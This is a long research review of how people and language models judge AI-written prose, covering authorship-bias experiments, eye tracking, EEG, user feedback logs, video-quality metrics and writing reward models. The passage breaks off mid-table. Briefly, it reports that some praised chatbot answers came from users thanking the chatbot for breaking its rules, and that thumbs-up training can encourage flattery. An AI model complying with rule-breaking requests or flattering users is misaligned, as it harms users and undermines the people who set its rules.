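Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. Then 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the style, such as "Cockney" or "Science Fiction". Some saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task.

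| Authors' names | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| **Swapped minus correct** | **13.7 points** | **34.3 points** |

So the names affected the models about two and a half times as much as they did people. The reasons the models gave for their choices often changed with the names. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction version when the names were correct, and dismissed the same words as excessive when the names were swapped. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models picked up this bias from human writing and from training on human preferences, but their experiment doesn't test where the bias came from. They ran the experiment between April and June 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

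A strict rule seems to have protected people from the bias. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Only 6 of 33 people chose that version when it carried Queneau's name, compared with 12 of 31 who saw the correct names. The models moved in the opposite direction, choosing it 11 times out of 38 with the correct names and 23 times out of 36 with the swapped ones. These groups are small, but there is no sign that people were more forgiving when they thought Queneau had broken his own rule.

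*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of the author's name on ratings of short fiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one. Some participants saw the name of a fictitious American writer, J. Taylor, above the story, some saw a line saying that the author was Claude, an AI system, and the rest saw neither. The 254 people in the analysis rated how creative, original and enjoyable the story was, and how likely they were to recommend it. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name.

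The two studies may not conflict. The gap of 0.20 points between the human and AI names has a margin of error of about 0.44, so it is compatible with a moderate penalty for AI, no penalty, or a small bonus. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect small effects. Haverals and Martin collected 2,780 choices, and the effect they found in people is small by the usual conventions.

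There are other possible explanations:

- **Comparison.** Participants in the Queneau study saw two names side by side, which makes authorship hard to ignore. When the names were swapped, one passage gained a human author just as the other lost one, so the 13.7 points combine two effects. Todasco and Cesare's participants saw one line above one story, and 43 of the original 300 couldn't correctly say afterwards who the author was.
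- **Prestige.** Queneau is a celebrated author, while J. Taylor doesn't exist. Haverals and Martin repeated their experiment with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar bias, but only in the models. For people, some of the effect could be respect for Queneau.
- **The question.** Choosing the better Cockney imitation is a different task from saying how much one enjoyed a story. People who don't know what good literary Cockney looks like may rely on the name.

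An experiment could separate the first two by showing readers the same passages alone or in pairs, with a famous author's name, an unknown author's name or no name.

The name did change how long Todasco and Cesare's participants thought the story had taken to write. They estimated about 148 minutes for J. Taylor and about 6 for Claude. People who gave higher estimates also tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.29. That doesn't prove that apparent effort causes enjoyment, since people who like a story may assume it took longer to write. But it suggests one reason a user might be unimpressed by a long, heartfelt message that a chatbot produced in a few seconds.

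Chatbot users almost always know that they are reading a chatbot's words. Ratings from people who don't know who wrote a text can show which of two texts they prefer on the words alone. But the developer also wants to measure how knowing that a chatbot wrote the text affects the reaction, and these ratings leave that out. This matters most for sentences whose effect depends on who is speaking. A reader may be touched by "I know how hard this is" from a widow but find it absurd from a chatbot.

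### What an average hides

Suppose 60% of readers love a chatty new reply and 40% hate it, while every reader slightly prefers a second new reply to the old one, choosing it 60% of the time. Both new replies get the same Bradley-Terry score.

If each reader answers only once, no analysis of the choices can tell the two cases apart, but asking the same readers again would. All of them would repeat their first choice with the chatty reply, whereas with the other reply they would repeat it only 52% of the time, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

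The problem grows when a developer makes many decisions this way. Suppose the developer makes ten choices about style, such as whether to use emoji or open with sympathy, and follows a 60% majority of readers each time. If a reader's taste on each choice is independent of her taste on the others, only 0.6% of readers get what they want every time, and more than a third dislike at least half of the decisions.

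Averages from real studies hide similar divisions. In the comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues, three trained readers and 19 general readers judged the quality of each prompted pair. The trained readers clearly preferred the human writers and the general readers preferred the AI, but pooling all 22 would give the AI excerpts about 53% of the votes, close to a tie. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it than one with the human name, while people who liked AI showed no such difference.

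Readers can even use the same word in opposite ways. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), people compared AI stories with human ones, and 67% of their preferences favoured the AI. Readers who understood kitsch as bad art had an estimated 91% chance of enjoying the AI story more if they thought the human story was kitschier, but only 29% if they thought the AI story was. For readers who associated kitsch with fluency, the chance rose from 52% in the first case to 80% in the second. An average kitsch rating would therefore mix complaints with something close to compliments. "Cringe" may have the same problem, since some people enjoy cringing.

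These are good reasons to keep each reader's answers. Marco and colleagues criticise studies that average ratings as if readers shared one standard and disagreement were noise. Individual answers also let a developer see whether a change pleases most people a little or delights some and displeases others. If the product can adapt to its users, the developer may not have to choose between these groups.

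But there are also good reasons to average readers' reactions. A chatbot needs a default style for new users, and the average reaction is the best guess when nothing is known about a particular user. A single answer also contains noise, which made up 23% of the variation in the ratings of paintings, so a developer who adapts to every click will partly be adapting to noise. Similarly, someone who divides 200 readers by age, country, education and attitude to AI will probably find a group that seems to hate the new style just by chance. She should choose the groups before looking at the results, or check the pattern with new readers.

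Developers should keep the individual answers, because they can average them later but can't recover them from an average. The records should include who gave each answer and what that reader knew about the author. Each reader also needs to give several answers. For a total of 1,000 answers, asking 100 readers ten questions each would reveal much more about private taste than asking 1,000 readers one question each, but it would represent the whole population less well.

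## What do bodies and behaviour reveal that readers do not report?

Ratings, choices and comments depend on readers describing their own reactions, and readers sometimes do this badly. A rater may be too polite to say that a kind reply made her cringe, or may have forgotten by the end of the page which sentence annoyed her. An implicit measure doesn't rely on the reader describing her reaction. Researchers can record, for example, how long her eyes rest on a phrase, or whether she frowns at it, deletes it or closes the chat, although people do all of these things for other reasons too.

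### What the instruments pick up

The main physical signals differ in speed and in what sets them off. The timings here are approximate.

| Signal | What researchers record | Timing | Causes other than dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye fixations | Where the eyes stop, and for how long | About a quarter of a second each | Difficulty, interest, long or rare words |
| Pupil size | How far the pupils widen | Begins within half a second, peaks after one or two | Dim light, mental effort, surprise, excitement |
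| Skin conductance | Sweat on the fingers | Begins after one to three seconds | Any excitement, pleasant or unpleasant |
| Facial muscles | Electrical activity in the muscles that frown and smile | Within about a second | Concentration, amusement, politeness |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp | Milliseconds | Surprise, effort, attention |
| Functional MRI | Blood oxygen in the brain | Peaks after about five seconds | Anything else that uses the same region |

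A long fixation shows that a reader spent time on a word, but not why. A reader who lingers on "you're not broken" may find it annoying, puzzling or touching. Pupil size doesn't show which, because pupils widen during hard mental work and any strong feeling, and they react even more to light.

Skin responses and brain-imaging signals lag behind reading, so both are better suited to whole passages than to single phrases unless researchers show the text slowly. At 240 words a minute, a person reads four words a second. If a skin response begins two seconds after an irritating phrase, the reader is already eight words past it. A brain-imaging signal peaks about twenty words after the phrase.

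Skin conductance follows arousal, or how worked up someone is, but indicates little about whether the feeling is pleasant. *NeuroDante*, a study of people listening to poetry, used it to measure arousal. *Effects of Aesthetic Chills on a Cardiac Signature of Emotionality* reports that skin conductance and heart rate consistently rise during aesthetic chills, the shivers people get from music or film. Mori and Iwanaga (2017), in *Two types of peak emotional responses to music*, found that chills and tears were both pleasurable, but chills came with higher skin conductance, while tears came with slower breathing and a faster heartbeat.

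Facial muscles come closest to separating pleasant from unpleasant feelings. People tend to tense the muscle that draws the eyebrows together when they see something unpleasant, and the one that lifts the corners of the mouth when they see something pleasant. In *The emotional power of poetry* (2017), Eugen Wassiliwizky and colleagues played recited poems to listeners while recording their skin and facial muscles and filming them for goosebumps. Listeners enjoyed the chills the poems gave them, and brain scans showed activity in regions involved in reward, but the frown muscle became more active during the chills. A program that treated frowning as dislike would therefore have given lower scores to the passages that moved people most.

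*Tears Falling on Goosebumps* used film clips to provoke tears and goosebumps. It found that facial and other bodily activity rose during goosebumps, rose further during tears, and was highest when the two coincided. These signals seem to indicate the strength of a reaction better than its type.

EEG gives the most precise timing. When a word doesn't fit what came before, as in "he spread the warm bread with socks", the voltage at the scalp dips, reaching its lowest point about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. This response, called the N400, is a good measure of how hard a word's meaning is to fit into the sentence, but a poor measure of irritation. A stock phrase grates partly because readers can see it coming, so the N400 should be small just when the reader is most irritated. A misjudged tone, such as an effusive apology for a lost parking permit, might produce a larger N400 because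 readers don't expect it.

*NeuroDante* has a useful way of separating style from content. Its participants heard both a poem and a prose paraphrase, and the researchers calculated

index = (response to poem − response to paraphrase) / (response to poem + response to paraphrase)

A positive value means a stronger response to the poem than to the same content in plain words. Developers could compare a gushing reply with a plain version in the same way. They would learn whether the gushing changed readers' responses, but not whether it charmed, confused or annoyed them.

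### From a brain region to a feeling

Inferring a particular mental state from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference, and it fails when many different states activate that region. Suppose a reader's anterior insula becomes active at "you're not broken". She may have cringed, because this is one of the regions that responded when Krach and colleagues' participants felt embarrassed for others. But it also responds when people watch someone in pain, and in many other situations, so the activity alone doesn't show that she cringed.

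Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what else a researcher needs to know:

P(cringe | activity) = P(activity | cringe) × P(cringe) / P(activity)

In a hypothetical example, a reader sees 1,000 sentences and cringes at 50. A brain region linked to embarrassment is active for 40 of those 50, but also for 285 of the other 950. Activity in the region therefore raises the probability that she cringed at a sentence from 5% to only 12% (40 of 325). An imaging study of embarrassment estimates how often the region is active when people are embarrassed, but not how often it is active during ordinary reading when they aren't.

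Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that often appears in research on persuasion, is ambiguous in the same way. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* notes that the lower part of this region is active both when people find something rewarding and when they think about other people's minds. If this part became active while Ana read "I know how hard this is", she might like the sentence or might be wondering who would write such a thing.

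Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by predicting what people will do without interpreting what they feel. The best-known example is *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (2012), by Emily Falk, Elliot Berkman and Matthew Lieberman. They scanned the brains of smokers watching advertisements from three television campaigns for a quit-smoking phone line, and asked them which campaign would work best. They then compared the number of calls to the line in the month before and the month after each campaign began. Activity in a part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which the researchers had chosen in advance based on earlier work, predicted how well the campaigns did, whereas the smokers' own judgments did not.

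This result suggests that a small group's brain activity can contain information about the public that the group doesn't report. But the study compared only three campaigns, and a random guess has a one-in-six chance of ranking them correctly. Scanning more smokers would make the brain measurements more precise but wouldn't change those odds.

Later work makes the approach more credible. *Harnessing Neuroimaging to Reduce Socioeconomic Disparities in Chronic Disease* describes several studies in which brain responses to health messages predicted changes in behaviour beyond what people's reports predicted. *Neurophysiological Profile of Antismoking Campaigns* cites research linking medial prefrontal activity to how often people clicked on antismoking messages online. *Computational meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases* describes the Buzz study, in which students heard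 ideas for television programmes in a scanner and then presented them to other students on video. The ideas that caught on had already produced responses in the first students' reward systems and in their mentalizing systems, which are involved in thinking about other minds.

These measures are better suited to shared taste than to private taste. *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing* uses a predictor that measures what different viewers' brain responses have in common and deliberately ignores individual differences. *Individual Differences in Brain Responses* warns that pooling people this way can make the brain results harder to interpret and wastes information that could help tailor messages. A developer might learn from pooled brain responses that the public will dislike a new style, but not which readers will.

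### Readers in front of an eye tracker

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people read good and bad replies differently. The replies came from OASST1, a public collection of assistant-style conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The study's subtitle refers to LLM responses, but people wrote these replies, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI prose.

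The researchers chose 360 prompts, each with the two replies that the volunteers had ranked furthest apart. They divided the prompts into eight sets of 45 and gave each set to three people, so there were 24 readers in all. Each reader judged the replies to 30 prompts and could skip up to 15 prompts they didn't know enough about. They read the prompt, read and rated each reply in turn, and then chose the one they preferred, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 60 times a second.

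Across 326 pairs, readers spent 0.20 standard deviations longer per word on the reply that the volunteers had rejected. Their first fixations on words were also longer (0.18), and they made more fixations per word (0.17). In the 107 pairs with annotations from all three readers, the difference in reading time was 0.26. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.20 means that the rejected reply took longer per word in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

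The preferred replies had slightly longer words, which usually take more time to read, so word length can't explain why people read the rejected ones more slowly. Reply length might explain it, because the preferred replies were also longer overall, and people may skim a long text, spending less time on each word.

A more serious problem is that the labels "preferred" and "rejected" record the choices of the OASST1 volunteers, not those of the readers whose eyes the researchers tracked. Those readers chose the "preferred" reply in only 58% of trials, and in only 42% for one set of prompts.

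This makes it unlikely that the readers slowed down mainly because of their own dislike. If they had, the trials in which they disagreed with the labels would have cancelled out most of the effect. To leave a difference of 0.20, the effect of a reader's own preference would have to be about

0.20 / (0.58 − 0.42) = 1.25 standard deviations,

which is implausibly large. The calculation is rough, partly because the researchers averaged reading times over people who had read the same text. Still, it suggests that something about the rejected replies slowed people down whether they liked them or not. Awkward wording could do this, as could the shorter length.

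The same readers wore electrodes on two fingers. Their skin conductance averaged 3.06 microsiemens for preferred replies and 3.05 for rejected ones, which is practically no difference.

### When the readers' own preferences count

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) fixed the problem with the labels. Its dataset covers 59 online workers who asked chatbots their own questions on topics they chose. The researchers used the workers' webcams to estimate where they were looking, and recorded their mouse movements about ten times a second. In 695 comparisons, workers saw two replies side by side and said which they preferred. The researchers then trained a model to predict these choices.

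Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, little better than chance. With the mouse and gaze data, the best model reached 64%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the comparisons they later used for testing, which lets information about the answers leak into the model. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

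Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, partly because people have to move the pointer over a long reply to scroll through it, which shows how far they read. For short replies, the model relied more on gaze. The signals barely predicted how someone would rate a reply from 1 to 5, explaining only about 5% of the variation.

These workers tended to spend longer on the reply they preferred. The apparent conflict with the OASST-ETC result may arise because OASST-ETC measured time per word, while the study of these workers mostly measured total time and how far they read. Someone who likes a reply may read each word quickly but spend longer overall because they read to the end. A developer who treated longer reading time as a sign of dislike could therefore be right when using time per word and wrong when using total time.

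The most recent EEG study reports higher accuracy on an easier problem. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded the brain activity of ten people as they judged whether AI-generated pictures matched a prompt. Their best model told "satisfied" from "unsatisfied" about 81% of the time, on data balanced between the two. It used EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the person pressed a button, to avoid picking up the movement.

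Those were pictures, which people can take in at a glance, and some had gross errors. A slightly condescending paragraph is a harder case. Zhang and colleagues also had everyone rate each picture twice and discarded trials where the two ratings differed. This gave the model cleaner labels but removed mixed reactions, which are probably common with tone. Their system is meant partly for people who can't easily speak or type, and even a crude signal of satisfaction could be valuable to them.

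Both studies trained their models to predict what people reported. If Ana politely says she is satisfied with a reply that made her wince, the training data will label her brain activity or mouse movements as signs of satisfaction. Such a model can replace some questions, but it cannot learn that people's answers were wrong.

### Gaze without a reader

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, used predicted eye movements to improve a reward model. Their method, GazeReward, used a separate model to predict how long a person would look at each word of the prompt and response, rather than tracking anyone's eyes. It then fed these predictions to the reward model along with the text.

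The researchers compared each reward model with the same model without gaze features, counting how often it gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred. These are the results for one of the three base models, Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Preference data | Without gaze | Best version with gaze | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 65.9% | 70.2% | 4.3 points |
| HelpSteer2 | 54.7% | 62.3% | 7.6 points |

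Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report relative gains of over 10%. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 62.3%, a relative increase of 13.9%, or 7.6 percentage points. That is about 28 more correct answers on the 364 test examples. The table shows the best of six ways of adding gaze, though the others also helped.

The gain looks real, but it can't come from information about the people who judged the responses. If g is the gaze model, the reward model calculates

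score = F(text, g(text))

and everything in g(text) comes from the text. Ana and Ben would get identical predicted eye movements, even if Ana had stopped reading in disgust after the first line.

Predicted gaze can still help, because a reward model trained on about 6,000 examples may not learn which words slow people down. The gaze models learned this from other collections, in which between 12 and 84 people had read material such as newspaper articles and novels. This general knowledge about reading may be useful in the same way as a list of rare words. A good test would be to give the reward model word frequency and length instead of predicted gaze. If they improved it as much, there would be no reason to think that anything about human attention was responsible.

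The OASST-ETC study compared real readers' gaze with predictions from one of the gaze models that GazeReward used. Readers spent 0.20 standard deviations longer per word on rejected replies than on chosen ones. The model predicted a smaller difference in the same direction, 0.12, which was no longer statistically significant in the 107 pairs with annotations from all three readers.

### Asking about something else

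Psychologists also try to measure attitudes indirectly, by asking people about something else. In the affect misattribution procedure, which Keith Payne and colleagues introduced in 2005, participants briefly see a word or picture, then a Chinese character they can't read. They say whether the character is pleasant, and try to ignore what came before it. People tend to rate the character higher if it follows something they like.

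A researcher could use this test on the phrase "you're not broken", but not on a whole reply, because nobody can read 200 words in a flash. Testing the phrase alone would also remove the situation that makes it kind or presumptuous. The test measures liking in general, so it couldn't distinguish cringe from boredom.

Reliability is also a concern, since answers are often fairly consistent within a session but less stable over time. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017) gave people indirect tests and direct questions on the same topics, then repeated both some weeks later. Scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.54 on average for the indirect tests and 0.75 for the direct questions. With a correlation of 0.54, a single reader's score could easily drop by chance, so a developer couldn't conclude from a drop that the reader had grown tired of the phrase. The average of a few hundred readers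 would be more dependable.

The procedure may also be less indirect than it looks. Later experiments found a much stronger effect when people noticed that the flashed item was influencing them, so participants who want to hide their opinion may be able to do so in this procedure too.

### Edits, retries and abandoned chats

Developers can see some of what users do without electrodes, because chatbot records already include complaints, repeated requests and clicks on the thumbs-down button. These come from people with real problems, who may have used the product for months and don't have to be recruited.

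The buttons are the simplest of these signals. According to earlier work that Chang and colleagues cite, only 1–3% of users click on them. A thumbs-down is probably honest, but the people who bother to click may differ from those who don't, and a click doesn't say whether the problem was a false fact or an irritating tone. (A thumbs-up has the further disadvantage that training on it can encourage flattery.)

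Users complain in words much more often. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every message after the first in 108 real conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback on the previous reply, nearly all of it negative. Much of this feedback was indirect, such as a request for something the reply had left out.

Finding this feedback automatically is harder. Two people agreed well on whether a message contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4o-mini, given the researchers' improved instructions, found only about 36% of the messages with feedback. About 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models would presumably do better.

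Even correctly identified praise can be misleading. In one of the two collections, many of the prompts that led to praise tried to get the chatbot to break its rules, and users were thanking it for complying. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore also reward rule-breaking.

A follow-up message is weaker evidence of failure than an explicit complaint. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports a trial in which 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up. Participants said that 30.0% of those conversations had failed, compared with 12.0% of the rest. Follow-ups are therefore a warning sign, but a program that counted every conversation with one as a failure would be wrong for 70% of them. One participant sent 16 follow-ups and still rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The program would also miss about a fifth of the failures, because those users asked once and left.

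Leaving is also ambiguous, since a user may close a chat because she has her answer or because she is fed up. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that some people gave up when an assistant drifted off topic, without trying to correct it. Copying the text isn't a sure sign of approval either. One participant said, "I just copy and paste it without thinking about the feedback".

Edits are more informative because they point to particular words. If Ana asks for an email to her boss and deletes "I hope this finds you in good spirits" before sending it, the developer knows which phrase she didn't want. But she may like the phrase herself and have deleted it because her boss doesn't.

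### How noisy are the traces?

Researchers disagree about whether such feedback is good enough to train on. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about. In one version they gave it the complaint, and in another it started from scratch. They then trained smaller models on the rewrites. For Mistral 7B, using complaints from the WildChat collection raised the score on MT-Bench, a test with 80 fairly short questions, from 5.77 to 6.32. On WildBench, which has longer, more complicated requests, the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

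One explanation is that complaints often reveal something the user hadn't asked for at first. A model trained on them may learn to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the instructions are already clear. Or the tests may have been unfair, because GPT-4 did the scoring.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, make the second argument. They had two models revise replies from real conversations, with or without the user's complaint. With the complaint, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases, up from 70%, and the smaller one in 53%, up from 26%. The researchers then selected cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked an LLM judge which was better. It chose the fixed reply only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. (Some of the other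 verdicts were ties.)

These figures are less reliable than they look, because another language model labelled each problem as fixed or not. When people checked a sample of its labels on the real conversations, agreement was poor (kappa 0.24). The experiment with deliberately damaged replies is more convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each reply and agreement was much higher (kappa 0.81). There, the judge chose the only fixed reply 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. The judges therefore missed some real improvements, but the size of the problem in ordinary conversations is uncertain.

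The damage in that experiment consisted of things like swapped names and reversed logic, which have a right answer, unlike complaints about tone. Before using the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a user who wanted a pasta recipe and only later said that it should be vegan. A language model classified just 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone. The filter makes sense for factual errors, but it could easily remove "please stop being so cheerful", the sort of complaint that someone studying observer-relative qualities wants to keep.

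### More truthful, or only different?

Suppose Ana says a reply was fine, but her frown muscle tensed as she read it. She may be hiding her annoyance, she may not have noticed it, or she may have been concentrating. We can't tell which from the muscle alone, so the tension doesn't prove that she misreported her reaction.

To show that an implicit measure is better than a self-report, researchers need a third fact that both could predict. Falk and colleagues used calls to the quit line. A developer could check whether frowning or a questionnaire better predicts who switches to another chatbot next month. If frowning predicted switching better, that wouldn't show it was the better measure of cringe, because people put up with embarrassing products that are useful and leave pleasant ones that are too expensive.

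I think implicit measures mostly provide different information from readers' own reports, rather than more truthful information. Cringing is partly a feeling, and it is hard to improve on an honest report of a feeling made soon afterwards. Bodies and behaviour are more useful for measuring things that people report badly, such as the exact moment of a reaction or small changes in their habits over several months. The two kinds of measure also work well together. A researcher could record activity in the frown muscle to find the sentence where a reader's expression changed, then show her that sentence again and ask what she was thinking. Her answer could help show whether she was reacting to the writing, perhaps because it seemed patronising, or to something unrelated, such as the sun in her eyes.

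Some of these measurements take much more work to collect than others. Zhang and colleagues needed a laboratory, a 64-channel EEG system and about an hour and a half with each person. Webcams are cheaper, but Chang and colleagues had to calibrate the gaze tracking in every session and removed 24 of their 83 workers after quality checks. Their prediction model also needs new mouse or gaze data for every new reply, so a developer would have to keep showing people the latest model's output. Logs of edits and retries take almost no work to collect by comparison.

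Inexpensive measures are also the easiest to collect secretly. Chang and colleagues stored no video and removed the workers' identities, but they warn that research like theirs could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. Hidden recording takes away the choice readers have with a questionnaire to keep their opinions to themselves. Readers who know about the camera may control their expressions, so the measure loses some of the spontaneity that made it attractive.

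## Can a model predict how readers will react?

A perceived-quality model is trained on people's ratings of some texts, then predicts how people would rate other texts that nobody has read yet. Unlike questionnaires, webcams and EEG caps, it doesn't need someone to read every new reply. Engineers have long used such models for phone calls and video with a good deal of success, but quality is easier to predict there than in writing.

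### Phone lines and films

ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* describes a method for predicting how people will rate speech over a telephone and reports results from a benchmark run in 1999 and 2000. The program aligns a clean recording in time with the version that came out at the other end of the line, then converts both to approximate what the ear picks up. It uses the difference between them to predict a mean opinion score.

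The traditional measures for pictures also need the original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the average squared difference between the pixels of the two versions. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares their brightness, contrast and structure, patch by patch. Both are fixed formulas, so researchers use viewers' ratings only to check them.

Netflix's engineers found that these formulas predicted viewers' ratings poorly on their own videos. In *Toward A Practical Perceptual Video Quality Metric*, Li, Aaron and colleagues (2016) compressed 34 six-second clips from Netflix's catalogue and some public clips to different degrees, producing about 300 damaged videos. Viewers watched each original followed by a damaged copy and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (not noticeable). The engineers averaged the ratings and rescaled them so that the original scored 100.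 Two copies of a crowd scene and two copies of a fox scene had similar PSNR values, about 31 and 34 decibels, but the crowd copies scored 82 and 96 with viewers while the fox copies scored 27 and 58.

The engineers' alternative, VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion), calculates how much visual information the copy has lost, how much visible detail it has lost, and how much the picture changes between frames. It then uses support vector regression, a method of fitting a curve to examples, to learn how these numbers relate to viewers' ratings:

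predicted rating = f(information lost, detail lost, motion)

Li and colleagues fitted f to some clips, then tested it on other clips and on three public collections of rated videos. The table gives the correlation between each measure's ranking of the videos and the viewers' ranking.

| Videos | PSNR | SSIM | VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix's test clips | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| VQEG HD | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
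| LIVE Mobile | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| LIVE | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

VMAF did best on the kind of video it was trained on, and on the LIVE dataset it was barely better than SSIM. Most of its accuracy on Netflix's clips came from a single measure of how much detail a clip had lost compared with the original. That measure scored 0.948 by itself, and the full model scored 0.953.

Ten years later, Netflix was still correcting it. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VMAF v1*, report that the old version tended to favour a high-resolution picture with compression faults over a softer one without them, even where the faults were annoying. It also assumed that viewers sat about three screen heights away. People hold a phone further away relative to its size and notice fewer faults, so the same file deserves a different score there. (An encoder can also game VMAF, like any fitted measure.)

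Engineers who have the original video know most of what viewers will want from a copy, because viewers nearly always want it to look like the original and there are few ways for it to differ. Netflix's model, VMAF, only had to deal with compression and resizing. Writing has no original. Nobody has a perfect condolence letter to compare a clumsy one with, and readers would disagree about which letter was perfect. Some video has no original to compare with either, and the software company Fora Soft points out that VMAF can't score live or user-generated video without a clean master copy. *UVQ* (Wang and Yang, 2022) describes Google's model for YouTube, which can judge a video without an original. That is closer to what a model of readers' reactions has to do.

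Ratings may also be the wrong thing to predict. Janowski and colleagues suggest that a rating test may draw people's attention to small drops in quality without showing whether they mind enough to act, for example by changing providers. A model that predicted the ratings perfectly would have the same weakness.

### Learning from an editor's changes

The nearest thing writing has to an original and a damaged copy is a paragraph before and after a good editor has worked on it. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used a collection called LAMP, in which experts had edited 1,282 AI-written paragraphs. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 for both versions. (Chakrabarty also led the study that compared creative-writing students with general readers.)

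The researchers trained several reward models on 1,000 of these paragraphs. The best was a version of ModernBERT, a fairly small model that reads text but doesn't generate it. It learned to predict a single paragraph's score and, at the same time, to pick the edited version from a pair shown in either order. Training penalised the squared error in the predicted score, and it penalised the choice more the less probability the model gave to the edited version.

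They then combined five datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which contains 4,729 pairs of texts, each with a judgement about which is better written. Experts made the judgements in four of the datasets, and the general public made them in LM Arena. The table shows how often four systems picked the preferred text. For Pangram, a commercial AI detector, the researchers counted the text it rated as less machine-written as its choice.

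| Dataset | What each pair compares | Pairs | Reward model | Pangram | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI text | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | Human and AI stories, or two AI stories | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
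| LM Arena | Two AI replies | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| **Plain average** | | | **74.3%** | **65.0%** | **64.3%** | **40.9%** |

The reward model's 74.3% is a plain average of the five results. If every pair counted equally, the figure would be 70.0%.

The reward model's near-perfect result on Synthetic Mirror doesn't show that it can judge writing, because Pangram got every pair right by detecting which text a person had written. GPT-4o wrongly chose the AI text in more than nine pairs out of ten, so it must also have detected a difference between human and AI text. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, Pangram did no better than chance. The reward model's 67.3% there is better evidence that it had learned something about quality.

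On LM Arena, the reward model did no better than chance. One possible reason is that its training data came from expert editors, whose tastes often differ from those of general readers. General readers may also have preferred a reply because it was more accurate or useful, which a model of prose quality can't be expected to predict. Either way, the model would give a developer almost no help in predicting which of two replies ordinary users would choose.

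The researchers also tested whether experts liked the revisions that the reward model selected. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and versions of the same models that had learned to edit produced 20 revisions of each. The reward model scored the revisions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked sets of three texts: the draft, a random remaining revision, and the revision with the highest score. Three writers ranked each set.

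The average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random revision and 1.58 for the model's choice, where 1 is best. Revision alone helped a little, and selection helped more. Overall, the writers preferred the higher-scoring text 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with the model 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and about 80% when it was above three points. A developer can therefore disregard small differences in score and ask people to compare those texts instead.

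Scores from a later version of the model are harder to interpret. The researchers added to its training data 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, all scored 7.5. They based these scores on the writers' standing, not on anyone's reaction. The new model then gave other passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while passages that AI models wrote from short prompts got medians between 4.8 and 6.6. The gap may reflect a real difference in quality, but the model had also been trained to score award-winning authors highly.

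### Detecting slop

Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the copy-editors' guide and asked each model to label texts as slop or not. The copy-editors had labeled about 35% of the texts as slop.

| Model | Texts it called slop | Share of those that editors also called slop | Share of the editors' slop it found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 38% | 12% | 0.01 |
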